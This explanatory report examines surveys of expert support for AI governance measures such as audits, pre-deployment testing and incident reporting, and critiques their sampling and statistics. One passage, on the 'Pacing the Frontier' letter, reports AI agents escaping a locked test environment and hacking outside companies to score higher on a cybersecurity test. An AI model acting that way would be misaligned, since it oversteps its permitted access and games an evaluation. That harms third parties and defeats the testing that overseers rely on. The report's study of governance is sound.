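# Surveys of expert and public support for specific AI governance measures

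## What do these surveys measure, and who answers them?

Since 2023, researchers have asked AI company staff, academics, campaigners and members of the public which governance measures they support. These measures are specific practices or rules for AI developers, such as an outside audit or a duty to report accidents. They are narrower than "regulation", which a person can favour in general while disliking every specific rule proposed. Most of the researchers found that large majorities supported most of the measures they listed, even among people who disagree about what is wrong with AI.

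### Two communities

The best-known disagreement of that sort is between two groups of experts, the AI safety and AI ethics communities. The safety community worries mainly about catastrophe, such as an advanced system escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. The ethics community worries mainly about harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of the workers who label its data. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety side to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger of superintelligent machines, and to a 2016 paper that turned such fears into technical research problems. The ethics side grew out of the social study of technology, critical theory and applied ethics. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it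 gained momentum once systems in everyday use began to do visible, documented harm. Ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, while engineers on the safety side object that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into anything they can build.

The two groups rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 3,555 papers by how each treated the other field, and put 95.4% of them under "disengagement". That figure overstates the divide, because the category includes every paper that never mentions the other field, and a paper on facial recognition has little reason to discuss runaway AI. Only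 32 papers fell under "radical confrontation", meaning they tried to discredit the other side.

If both groups liked the same measure, legislators could require it without first deciding whether discrimination today is worse than catastrophe later. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argued that both camps want AI regulated, but that by attacking each other they let technology companies that would prefer no binding rules dominate the lobbying.

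### Agreement without shared reasons

This kind of convergence is usually called an incompletely theorised agreement, a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein 1994) gives the example of endangered species. One person wants to protect them out of a duty to nature, another because they keep ecosystems stable, and another because some obscure species may yield a medicine, but all of them can back the same statute. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) describes the technique behind such agreements, in which people who disagree about an abstraction try to agree on something more particular.

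Sunstein also described the opposite kind of incomplete agreement, in which people accept a general principle but leave open what it requires. For example, people who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Legislators agree that regulation should be "feasible" or should provide "a margin of safety", and officials who took no part in the agreement later decide what those words mean. In a show of hands this looks like the endangered-species case, since everybody says yes. But unlike a vote to protect a species, a vote for "a margin of safety" commits people to very little until somebody defines it.

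Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, applied the idea of incompletely theorised agreements to AI policy. They recommended such agreements between "near-term" and "long-term" scholars, roughly the ethics and safety camps under older labels, when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon. They also warned against vague agreements. A certification scheme with named safety tests is a policy, but anyone could sign a statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas thought an agreement like that would be the worst of both worlds, because it would discourage people from arguing out their differences without producing any policy. They added that even a concrete agreement may prove brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits.

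Arnold and Toner went further and listed measures that they thought could satisfy both camps:

- more AI expertise and capacity inside government
- investment in the science of measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are
- independent third-party audits, which federal agencies could encourage by buying only certified systems
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with government money and investigatory powers behind it
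- disclosure duties for high-stakes AI, covering such things as training data and internal test results
- clear liability for developers whose systems do harm

They drew the list from their own policy research and from conversations with advocates, so it is an informed guess about what both sides would accept. A survey can check that guess if people from both sides answer questions about the same measures.

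### The measures that recur

Pre-deployment testing, third-party audits and incident reporting often appear in these surveys. All three now have counterparts in law or practice, which give some idea of how much detail the short survey labels leave out.

Pre-deployment testing means assessing an AI system for risks before release. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) described it to their respondents as a comprehensive assessment that covers foreseeable misuse and dangerous capabilities and informs the decision to deploy. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models), requires a developer to publish a report before releasing such a model, including a summary of the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework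 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but in September it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Somebody who agrees that companies should "test models before release" might have either arrangement in mind, while an ethics researcher might instead be thinking of tests for racial bias.

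A third-party audit is an assessment of a model or company by someone independent of the developer. Uuk and colleagues asked experts about a version in which the auditor could be a government or an independent body and would get technical access to the model, such as the ability to retrain it slightly and see what changes. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, amid doubts about how mature the science is and how independent the evaluators are. Those doubts also matter for surveys, because an item that mentions "independent audits" usually leaves respondents to imagine who pays the auditor.

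Incident reporting means disclosing harms, near misses or security breaches to a government, other companies or the public. Under SB 53, for example, developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Members of the public can also file reports, according to the copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that also deal with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Which events a law covers depends on how it defines an incident. When AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI case, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

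### Reading an agreement score

Most of the expert surveys use a five-point agreement item. The respondent reads a statement and chooses between "strongly disagree", "somewhat disagree", "neither agree nor disagree", "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". In the 2023 survey of lab practices by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, one statement read: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." (AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.)

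Researchers boil the answers down in two ways. The agreement rate is the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agree. For the mean score, each answer gets a number, from −2 for "strongly disagree" through 0 for "neither" to 2 for "strongly agree", and the researchers take the average. The two can diverge a good deal. Here is an invented example with 100 respondents:

| Answer | Outside audits | Warning rival companies before a release |
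|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (2) | 80 | 10 |
| Somewhat agree (1) | 10 | 80 |
| Neither (0) | 10 | 0 |
| Somewhat disagree (−1) | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly disagree (−2) | 0 | 10 |
| **Agreement rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Mean score** | **1.7** | **0.8** |

For audits the mean is (2 × 80 + 1 × 10) / 100 = 1.7. For warnings it is (2 × 10 + 1 × 80 − 2 × 10) / 100 = 0.8. Both results could be reported as "90% agree", although support for audits is mostly strong and nobody opposes them, while support for warnings is mostly mild and 10% of respondents strongly oppose them.

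A mean of 0 could come from people with no opinion or from an even split between strong supporters and strong opponents. The mean also treats the step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" as equal to the step from "somewhat" to "strongly", but only by convention. Respondents can often answer "I don't know", and the agreement rate depends on whether they are counted. If 60 people agree, 20 disagree and 20 don't know, the rate is 60% with the last group in the denominator and 75% without it. Some people also tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

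### Who gets asked, and who replies

In a probability sample, every member of a defined population, such as adults in the United States, has a known chance of selection. This justifies quoting a margin of error, which is about 3 percentage points either way when 1,000 people are drawn at random and opinion is evenly split. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, typically by joining an online panel that pays for completed questionnaires. Pollsters can weight such a sample to match the population on age, sex or education, but not on anything they did not measure, such as how much a person already worries about technology.

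Expert surveys on governance measures have mostly used purposive samples, in which researchers pick respondents for their expertise. This is reasonable because there is no register of AI governance experts to sample at random, and most members of the public have never had to think about model audits. However, the results describe only the people selected. A conventional margin of error does not apply, and a different team with different contacts might have chosen different people.

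Some people invited to a survey do not answer. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts and 76 replied, a response rate of 25%. If 90% of the respondents in such a survey agreed with a measure, they would make up 22.5% of everyone invited. The views of the other 75% are unknown, so the true share among all invitees could in principle be anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5%, though the extremes are unlikely. Some groups are also less likely to reply than others. Industry staff made up 17.2% of the experts Uuk and colleagues approached but only 7.9% of those who replied.

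### Should it happen, would it work, does it come first?

Surveys on governance measures ask different questions, though people often quote the results as if they all measured "support". Schuett and colleagues asked what labs *should* do. Uuk and colleagues asked whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and public health dangers, and harmful bias. A person can sensibly answer the two questions differently. Someone may want audits for basic accountability but doubt that they will do much about bias, or may think a measure would work but oppose it as too intrusive.

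Uuk and colleagues also told their experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator oversaw them. The answers therefore address the measure itself rather than concerns about enforcement. A high rating describes the measure at its best, which may differ considerably from what a legislature would pass and an agency could run.

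Neither question makes respondents choose between measures. A respondent can strongly agree with all 27, but a regulator with a limited budget cannot adopt them all at once. Measuring priority requires a forced choice, a question that makes respondents pick some options over others. Uuk and colleagues included a mild one by asking each expert to select the ten measures that would work best in combination. If every expert had picked ten at random, each measure would have appeared on 37% of the lists (10 divided by 27), so the baseline for judging a result is 37%, not zero. Ten places also leave room for testing, audits and incident reporting together, so an expert could choose all three without saying which matters most.

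### Three explanations for a high agreement rate

Suppose 90% of a mixed group of experts agree with a measure. One explanation is cross-agenda synergy, meaning that the same version of the measure reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk. An incident register could do this if it recorded both wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and cases of AI agents breaking out of a test environment. If this explanation is right, safety and ethics experts should each rate the measure effective against the harm they care about, and support should stay high when the question specifies who must report what, and to whom.

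Alternatively, the item may be vague, so that respondents agree with a phrase and each fills in the details that suit them, as Sunstein's legislators did with "a margin of safety". Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statements had raised agreement. If vagueness explains the agreement, support should fall, or split along community lines, once the question specifies who does the testing, which tests they use and the penalty for failing.

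The remaining possibility is that the agreement reflects who answered. Researchers who study AI governance tend to invite people they know of, and those who reply may already favour strong oversight. The agreement among respondents would then be real, but it should be weaker in a sample that includes more people from industry, other branches of AI research or the general public.

These explanations can all be true at once. A measure might serve both communities and still get twenty percentage points of its support from vague wording and from inviting respondents who were likely to agree. Separating these effects requires comparing the results with answers to a more specific question from the same people, or with answers to the same question from different people.

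## Do lab staff, academics and civil society agree on what AI labs should do?

Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts in spring 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal and most of AI companies' safety practices were voluntary. They wanted to know which practices already had enough support to become industry norms and perhaps later law. They invited 92 experts, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May.

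### Who answered, and what they read

The researchers chose organisations first and then people within them, judging expertise by publications and job roles. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits (people could tick more than one sector). Nobody reported working for a government. Lab staff made up 49% of the 51 respondents. The published figure is 43.9% because it is a share of the 57 boxes ticked rather than the number of people.

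The lab staff surveyed were probably mostly safety and governance specialists, since Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a track record in those areas. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an employer, though some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked there. Schuett and colleagues grouped respondents by employer rather than by what worried them, so their data can show whether lab staff and academics disagree, but not whether the safety and ethics communities do.

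Each respondent saw up to 50 statements beginning "AGI labs should". The statements came from four places:

- what individual labs already did, such as assessing risks before a release
- what individual labs had announced they would do, such as commissioning outside audits of models
- proposals in the research literature, such as incident reporting
- conversations with experts and colleagues

The survey had thirty compulsory statements and twenty optional ones. The 51 respondents gave 2,285 answers, about 45 each, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes. That leaves at most about fifteen seconds per statement, which is enough to react to an idea but hardly enough to think through how an audit would work or what it would delay.

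### Strong support for almost everything

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The mean score across all 50 statements was 1.39 on the scale from −2 to 2. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements and *strongly* agreed with 28.

Seven statements reached 98% agreement (50 of 51 respondents), including pre-deployment risk assessment, third-party model audits and dangerous-capability evaluations (tests for abilities such as manipulating people or assisting misuse). Incident reporting had 96% agreement and a mean of 1.72, with 49 people agreeing, one strongly disagreeing and one answering "don't know". Since each respondent accounts for about two percentage points, the order within this top group means very little.

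Support was weakest for telling other labs before deploying a powerful model, with a mean score of 0.44. While 42% agreed, only 13% disagreed, and most of the rest chose "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know". The statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones drew the most disagreement, at 16%, and had a mean score of 0.64. Letting researchers from rival labs scrutinise a model before release had a mean score of 0.72, with 15% against.

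Almost everybody agreed that labs should report incidents to "appropriate state actors and other AGI labs". Fewer agreed that labs should notify these recipients before a deployment, with 73% supporting notice to a state actor and 42% to other labs. This may be because reporting an accident is embarrassing, but announcing a launch gives rivals commercial information and gives officials time to object. Schuett and colleagues wondered whether respondents also doubted that labs would ever notify each other.

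Something similar happened with rules for releasing models. The statement that labs should set "appropriate safety restrictions" after deployment scored 1.80. Three particular ways of restricting a release did worse:

- releasing in stages, to a few users first (1.33)
- not open-sourcing a powerful model without showing that it is safe to do so (1.25)
- keeping the model on the company's own servers and letting customers use it only through an interface (1.19)

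This is what one would expect if vague words such as "appropriate" had inflated the highest scores. The comparison isn't clean, though, because companies would also have to do more to follow the specific statements. Schuett and colleagues offered a different explanation, that even these statements were too general because the right way to release a model depends on context. Elsewhere they suggested that abstract wording had *raised* agreement. It could have raised agreement with some statements and lowered it with others, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the consensus it produced.

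### Did lab staff agree more than outsiders?

According to the published analysis, lab staff, academics and civil society did agree on what AI labs should do. The mean agreement score was 1.54 for lab staff, significantly higher than the 1.36 for civil society and the 1.16 for academics. In *New Survey*, a summary from June 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues concluded that the experts closest to the technology appeared to agree most. That would be encouraging, since they would have to follow the rules.

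The paper's own data doesn't support this result well. The paper also reports each sector's mean score for every statement, and averaging those 50 scores gives 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society. Weighting each statement by how many people answered it doesn't reproduce the published figures either. On the 30 compulsory statements, academics score highest at 1.61, followed by civil society at 1.45 and lab staff at 1.42. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, which is large enough to reverse the ranking.

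A separate problem is that the significance test must have treated every rating, rather than every person, as a separate observation. Schuett and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test. Its statistic, U, can be calculated by comparing every possible pair of one lab answer and one academic answer, adding 1 when the lab answer is higher and ½ for a tie, so U can never exceed the number of pairs. With one average score per person, 25 lab staff and 13 academics make 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, but the reported U is 325,295, about a thousand times that.

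Ratings from one person are not independent, because somebody who likes regulation, or who readily clicks "strongly agree", will give high ratings repeatedly. The test counts that one disposition about 45 times. If, for example, two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.2, the usual correction for clustered data is 1 + (45 − 1) × 0.2 = 9.8, so roughly ten ratings carry as much information as one independent rating. Standard errors would be about three times too small (the square root of 9.8), and an uncorrected p-value of 0.001 would be near 0.3 after correction.

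The reported U for the comparison between lab staff and civil society, 1,106,715, can't come from the comparison described. U can't exceed the number of pairs, and even if all 25 lab staff and all 13 civil-society respondents had rated all 50 statements, there would be only 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs. So there is probably an error in the analysis as well as a questionable choice of method.

The scores for individual statements are more informative:

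| Statement (shortened) | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Report safety incidents | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
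| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Let other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lab staff, academics and civil society have nearly the same views on testing, audits and incident reporting. Lab staff seem less supportive than the other two groups of pausing and of involving the state, and more supportive of scrutiny by fellow researchers. This may reflect self-interest, with labs happy to be open among colleagues but wary of anyone who could stop them.

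However, none of these gaps was statistically significant. That isn't strong evidence of agreement, because the item-level comparison included only 11 academics and 11 civil-society respondents, and it used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Only a very large gap would have been significant. In a rougher comparison of lab staff with everyone else, three of 50 gaps were larger than twice their standard error (pausing, notifying a state actor and inter-lab scrutiny). Chance alone would produce two or three, so this survey can't establish whether the pattern is real.

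### Agreement in principle

Two reviewers assessed the survey for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Both rated it highly but doubted that the consensus meant as much as it seemed to.

The first reviewer objected that the statements measured agreement in principle without making respondents weigh trade-offs, such as whether they would still support outside audits that significantly delayed product releases. The abstract of The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) also raises the concern that safety-minded people were over-represented. Schuett and colleagues had partly conceded this in their paper, writing that their list of invitees probably leaned towards people they knew.

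The objection about trade-offs seems right, and the wording of the statements supports it. Respondents were asked whether labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage, whether a "significant fraction" of employees should work on safety, and whether development should pause if "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities are found. To disagree, a respondent would almost have to defend inadequate security. The statements also set no dates, so one respondent could have endorsed a duty that starts immediately and another a duty that starts just before AGI.

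Schuett and colleagues had anticipated this too. They called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because practices with broad support give later researchers something to make concrete. This is a reasonable defence of the survey's original purpose. Someone drafting an auditing standard benefits from knowing that hardly any of these experts reject auditing outright, and it would have been premature to ask about the details of a practice that barely existed. The defence is weaker for the paper's suggestion that legislators could use the findings to *prioritise* interventions, because a survey in which seven practices tie at 98% doesn't show which one to fund first.

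The second reviewer raised a problem of circularity. If researchers base survey statements on what labs already do, it is unsurprising that lab staff agree with them. Circularity can't explain the highest-rated items, because academics and civil society rated risk assessments and dangerous-capability evaluations about as highly as lab staff did. But it does affect the 85.2% average, which would have been lower for a list with harsher items.

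Although three sectors backed the statements, most of them were about the safety community's problems. When asked what was missing, respondents suggested another 50 practices, including caps on model size and protection for whistleblowers. Several were concerns of the ethics community, such as disclosing the labour practices behind training data, disclosing environmental costs and setting up ways for affected communities to give feedback. The original list had a statement about espionage and one about military-grade security, but nothing on the people who label data.

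The second reviewer also thought it a leap to conclude from the survey that labs "need to improve" their risk management. That criticism is a little harsh, because Schuett and colleagues combined the answers with public information, which suggested that no lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. If that is right, there is a gap between what experts say labs should do and what labs do, though how much closing it would reduce risk is a separate question.

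### What labs have done since 2023

Three years later, the most popular practices exist, but in fairly weak forms, and outside audits are the clearest case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Most third-party assessors work from public information and public products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under a private contract, and they can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes.

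Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They put the best of current practice at level 1 and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they also know what access labs give. Two of the paper's authors, Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung, had helped run the 2023 survey. A level 1 audit and a level 4 audit would both have satisfied the statement that got 98% agreement in that survey.

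Written safety frameworks have spread faster. In these documents, a company says which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or expanded such frameworks, but some of the frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The index said it remained unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer, much as the 2023 respondents had.

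Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The grades deserve some caution because the institute campaigns on AI risk and its indicators include whether a company answered its questionnaire. Its findings about particular commitments are more useful, most strikingly those on pausing. In 2023, 92% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

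The 2023 agreement may have been sincere despite these retreats. Respondents answered as individuals, and few of them could have committed their employers to anything. The statement "AGI labs should pause" is also about all the labs at once, and a person can want every lab to pause while opposing a pause by one lab alone. Schuett and colleagues heard this reasoning at a workshop they held for invitees on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open. Participants said that labs might accept lower profits for more safety only if their rivals did the same, and that each lab feared a less responsible one reaching AGI first.

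### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 employees of the leading labs made that argument in public. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the victims, the AI platform Hugging Face, had contained the intrusion and alerted law enforcement before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Some outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. OpenAI has not confirmed that, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

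In 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They did not ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They argued that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

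The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and 267 withheld their names. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and at least four of the Google DeepMind researchers who had taken the 2023 survey. By 4 August, more than 1,300 people had signed.

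The signatories far outnumber the 25 lab staff surveyed in 2023, and they include engineers, recruiters and salespeople as well as safety teams. The list shows that open support for being able to slow down is common and respectable inside these companies, including near the top. But it can't be used to calculate an agreement rate, because a petition doesn't distinguish staff who disagreed from staff who never saw it, and the number who saw it is unknown. Anthropic staff supplied almost half of the signatures and Google staff a sixth, although Google employs far more people. The difference could reflect opinion, company culture or how the organisers spread the word.

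Signing was also easier for some people than for others. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed much the same idea, so its employees were hardly defying their employer by signing. The list also opened a week after a frightening breach, so the signatures may reflect alarm as well as settled opinion.

Signers also disagreed about what they were supporting. The seventy who left public comments are probably not typical of the rest, but their views varied widely. Luke Bennett of Anthropic wrote that there was nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now. John Schulman, chief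 scientist at Thinking Machines, preferred that labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive.

The signers agreed on a phrase and left its content for later, which in Sunstein's terms resembles the "margin of safety" more than the endangered-species law. Outsiders soon began to supply some of that content. In *STATEMENT*, a press release, US congressman Gottheimer (2026) said he supported the letter because the recent hacks showed the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". Some signers would welcome that reading of the letter, but Schulman and Achiam might not.

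The letter also provides little evidence about common ground with people worried about present harms, because its subject, automated AI development, comes from the safety agenda. A few commenters raised other concerns. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, for example, mentioned discrimination and privacy violations alongside loss of control. But people could sign the letter without sharing those concerns.

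It is unclear whether lab staff have changed their minds since 2023, especially about involving the state, which they supported least. The letter doesn't settle this, because asking a government to help build tools is different from agreeing to notify one before each launch. The Unjournal's evaluation manager called for a new survey with more careful sampling and sharper questions. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put such questions to lab employees. The closest is the questionnaire behind the AI Safety Index, which covered companies' whistleblowing policies, outside testing and internal use of models. Five of the nine companies replied, and they described their own practices, not what their employees think labs should do.

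## Do the same measures look effective against both bias and catastrophic risk?

The 2023 lab survey covered what labs should do but not which harms each measure would prevent, so it couldn't show whether the same measure addresses different concerns. In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues had 76 experts rate each of 27 measures separately against four risks. An expert could therefore answer that audits would help against biological weapons but do little about discrimination. This appears to be the most direct published evidence on whether the same measures work against both bias and catastrophic risk.

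### Whose measures, and which risks?

The sample did include both communities. Twenty-nine respondents worked on AI safety, 14 on discrimination and bias, 13 on democratic processes, 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 8 on critical infrastructure. Those who agreed to be named included people from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, as well as from AlgorithmWatch and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which study AI's effects on society.

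The list of measures was less balanced. Uuk and colleagues drew it from policy documents and research papers, and cited the 2023 lab survey as a source for 15 of the 27. They had first tried out a list of 37 measures on fifteen people at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre in California. The survey therefore tests whether measures that mostly come from the safety agenda would also reduce bias. It provides much less evidence on whether the ethics community's proposals would reduce catastrophic risk, because the list included few of them. Respondents had to write in ideas such as published impact assessments, public consultation before a release, and ethics committees with members from different regions.

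The four risks came from the EU's AI Act. The one closest to catastrophic risk was "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" ("weapons risks" from here on), which also covered other serious threats to public health and safety. An AI system escaping human control, which many safety researchers fear most, was not a separate category.

### What works for weapons and what works for bias

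This table gives the share of all 76 respondents who agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each risk:

| Measure | Weapons risks | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 91% | 91% | 72% | 70% |
| Third-party audits | 87% | 79% | 62% | 79% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 86% | 82% | 70% | 78% |
| Input and output filtering | 84% | 68% | 51% | 66% |
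| Outside check on a company's own testing | 83% | 79% | 63% | 74% |
| Deep model access for vetted researchers | 82% | 75% | 66% | 80% |
| Risk thresholds | 78% | 72% | 51% | 54% |
| Whistleblower protection | 75% | 72% | 66% | 70% |
| Capability restrictions | 75% | 72% | 49% | 33% |
| Identity checks on customers | 70% | 62% | 53% | 39% |
| Information security | 66% | 63% | 49% | 36% |
| Safety drills | 63% | 64% | 43% | 34% |

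Most respondents expected 19 of the 27 measures to reduce both weapons risks and bias. Fourteen measures had a majority for all four risks.

Bias was not usually the hardest risk to reduce. Audits, pre-deployment assessments, thresholds and filtering all scored lowest for risks to democratic processes and highest for weapons risks. Across the whole list, 19 measures scored lower for democratic processes than for bias. Incident reporting scored higher for democratic processes, but only by two people.

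The measures that work for weapons but not for bias mostly keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Capability restrictions have the largest gap between the two, at 42 percentage points. They limit what a released model can do, for example by stopping it from browsing the web or carrying out long tasks alone. Information security protects the model from theft, and identity checks screen customers before they get access to easily misused models. These measures don't help much when an honest employer uses a model that treats applicants unfairly.

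Hardly any measure was rated more effective against bias than against weapons risks, and those that were led by only a few points. This is unsurprising, since the list came mainly from the safety agenda. The closest to a bias measure was data curation, which means filtering the material a model learns from. Overall agreement that it would work was slightly higher for weapons risks (71%) than for bias (66%). But 47% *strongly* agreed that it would reduce bias, more than for any other measure, while 33% strongly agreed that it would reduce weapons risks.

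Strong agreement also varied less for audits than for incident reporting. Uuk and colleagues describe incident reporting as the most effective measure in the survey, and it ranks first for three of the four risks. For bias, however, five measures scored higher. Strong agreement on incident reporting fell from 58% for weapons risks to 33% for bias, while for audits it was 43% for weapons risks and 46% for bias. Audits therefore look like the better choice for a single measure to address both bias and catastrophic risk.

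Incident reporting may score lower on bias because of how the survey described it. The item covered sharing reports of concrete harms and near misses, along with intelligence about cyber threats, with "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". Discrimination is harder to report this way than a break-in because it often shows up only as a pattern across thousands of decisions, none of which need look like an incident on its own.

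### Did the same people see both benefits?

Similar percentages for two risks could come from different respondents. If half a sample thought a measure reduced only bias and the other half thought it reduced only weapons risks, both percentages would be 50% even though no respondent thought the measure reduced both.

For the leading measures, the published totals show that most respondents agreed that the same measure reduces both weapons risks and bias. Of the 76 respondents, 66 agreed that audits reduce weapons risks and 60 agreed that they reduce bias, so at least 66 + 60 − 76 = 50 (66%) must have agreed with both. The same calculation gives minimums of 48 for pre-deployment assessment, 47 for researcher access and 46 for incident reporting. For capability restrictions, between 6 and 25 respondents must have agreed with both.

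Most of these experts thought that audits would reduce both risks. Everyone rated every risk, and Uuk and colleagues published the ratings only for the whole sample, so we can't tell whether the specialists in discrimination agreed. In principle, all 60 people who expected audits to reduce bias could have been among the 62 who specialise in something else. That is very unlikely, but the bias ratings still mainly reflect the opinions of people who don't study bias.

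### The same audit, or just the same word?

The audit item described who would assess the model and with what access, but not what the auditor would look for. A test of whether a model can help design a virus has almost nothing in common with a test of whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names. Respondents may have been endorsing two different audits, in which case their answers would not show that a single measure works against both bias and catastrophic risk.

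Under "external assessment of testing procedure", outside firms would check only how well a company tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. Seventy-four percent of respondents agreed that this would effectively reduce bias, even though a company could run those tests flawlessly on a model that discriminates against half the population.

Many respondents may have read the item as "outsiders check the company's testing" and approved of that. This seems more likely than the charitable reading, that a company used to outside inspection becomes more careful about everything. If they did read it that way, the scores for the other forms of outside scrutiny are probably somewhat inflated too.

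The respondents didn't simply agree that every measure would work. Only 33% thought capability restrictions would work against bias, and only 16% thought that unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, would protect democratic processes. They were willing to say that a measure wouldn't work when its description made the mechanism clear. The measures that score well on every risk mostly specify who examines a company or whom it must inform, but not what the examiners look at or what the company reports.

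The experts were more doubtful in their written comments than in their ratings. Uuk and colleagues summarised about 120 pages of these comments with some help from an AI model, then checked the result. Some commenters thought auditors might struggle to identify biases or risks that develop slowly. Others pointed to the lack of standard evaluation methods and the need for auditors to be independent. Several said pre-deployment assessments could be feasible for some risks, such as weapons, but worried that companies doing their own assessments would lean towards releasing the product. Commenters thought drills were useful for sudden emergencies but less so for bias or damage to democracy, which matches the ratings.

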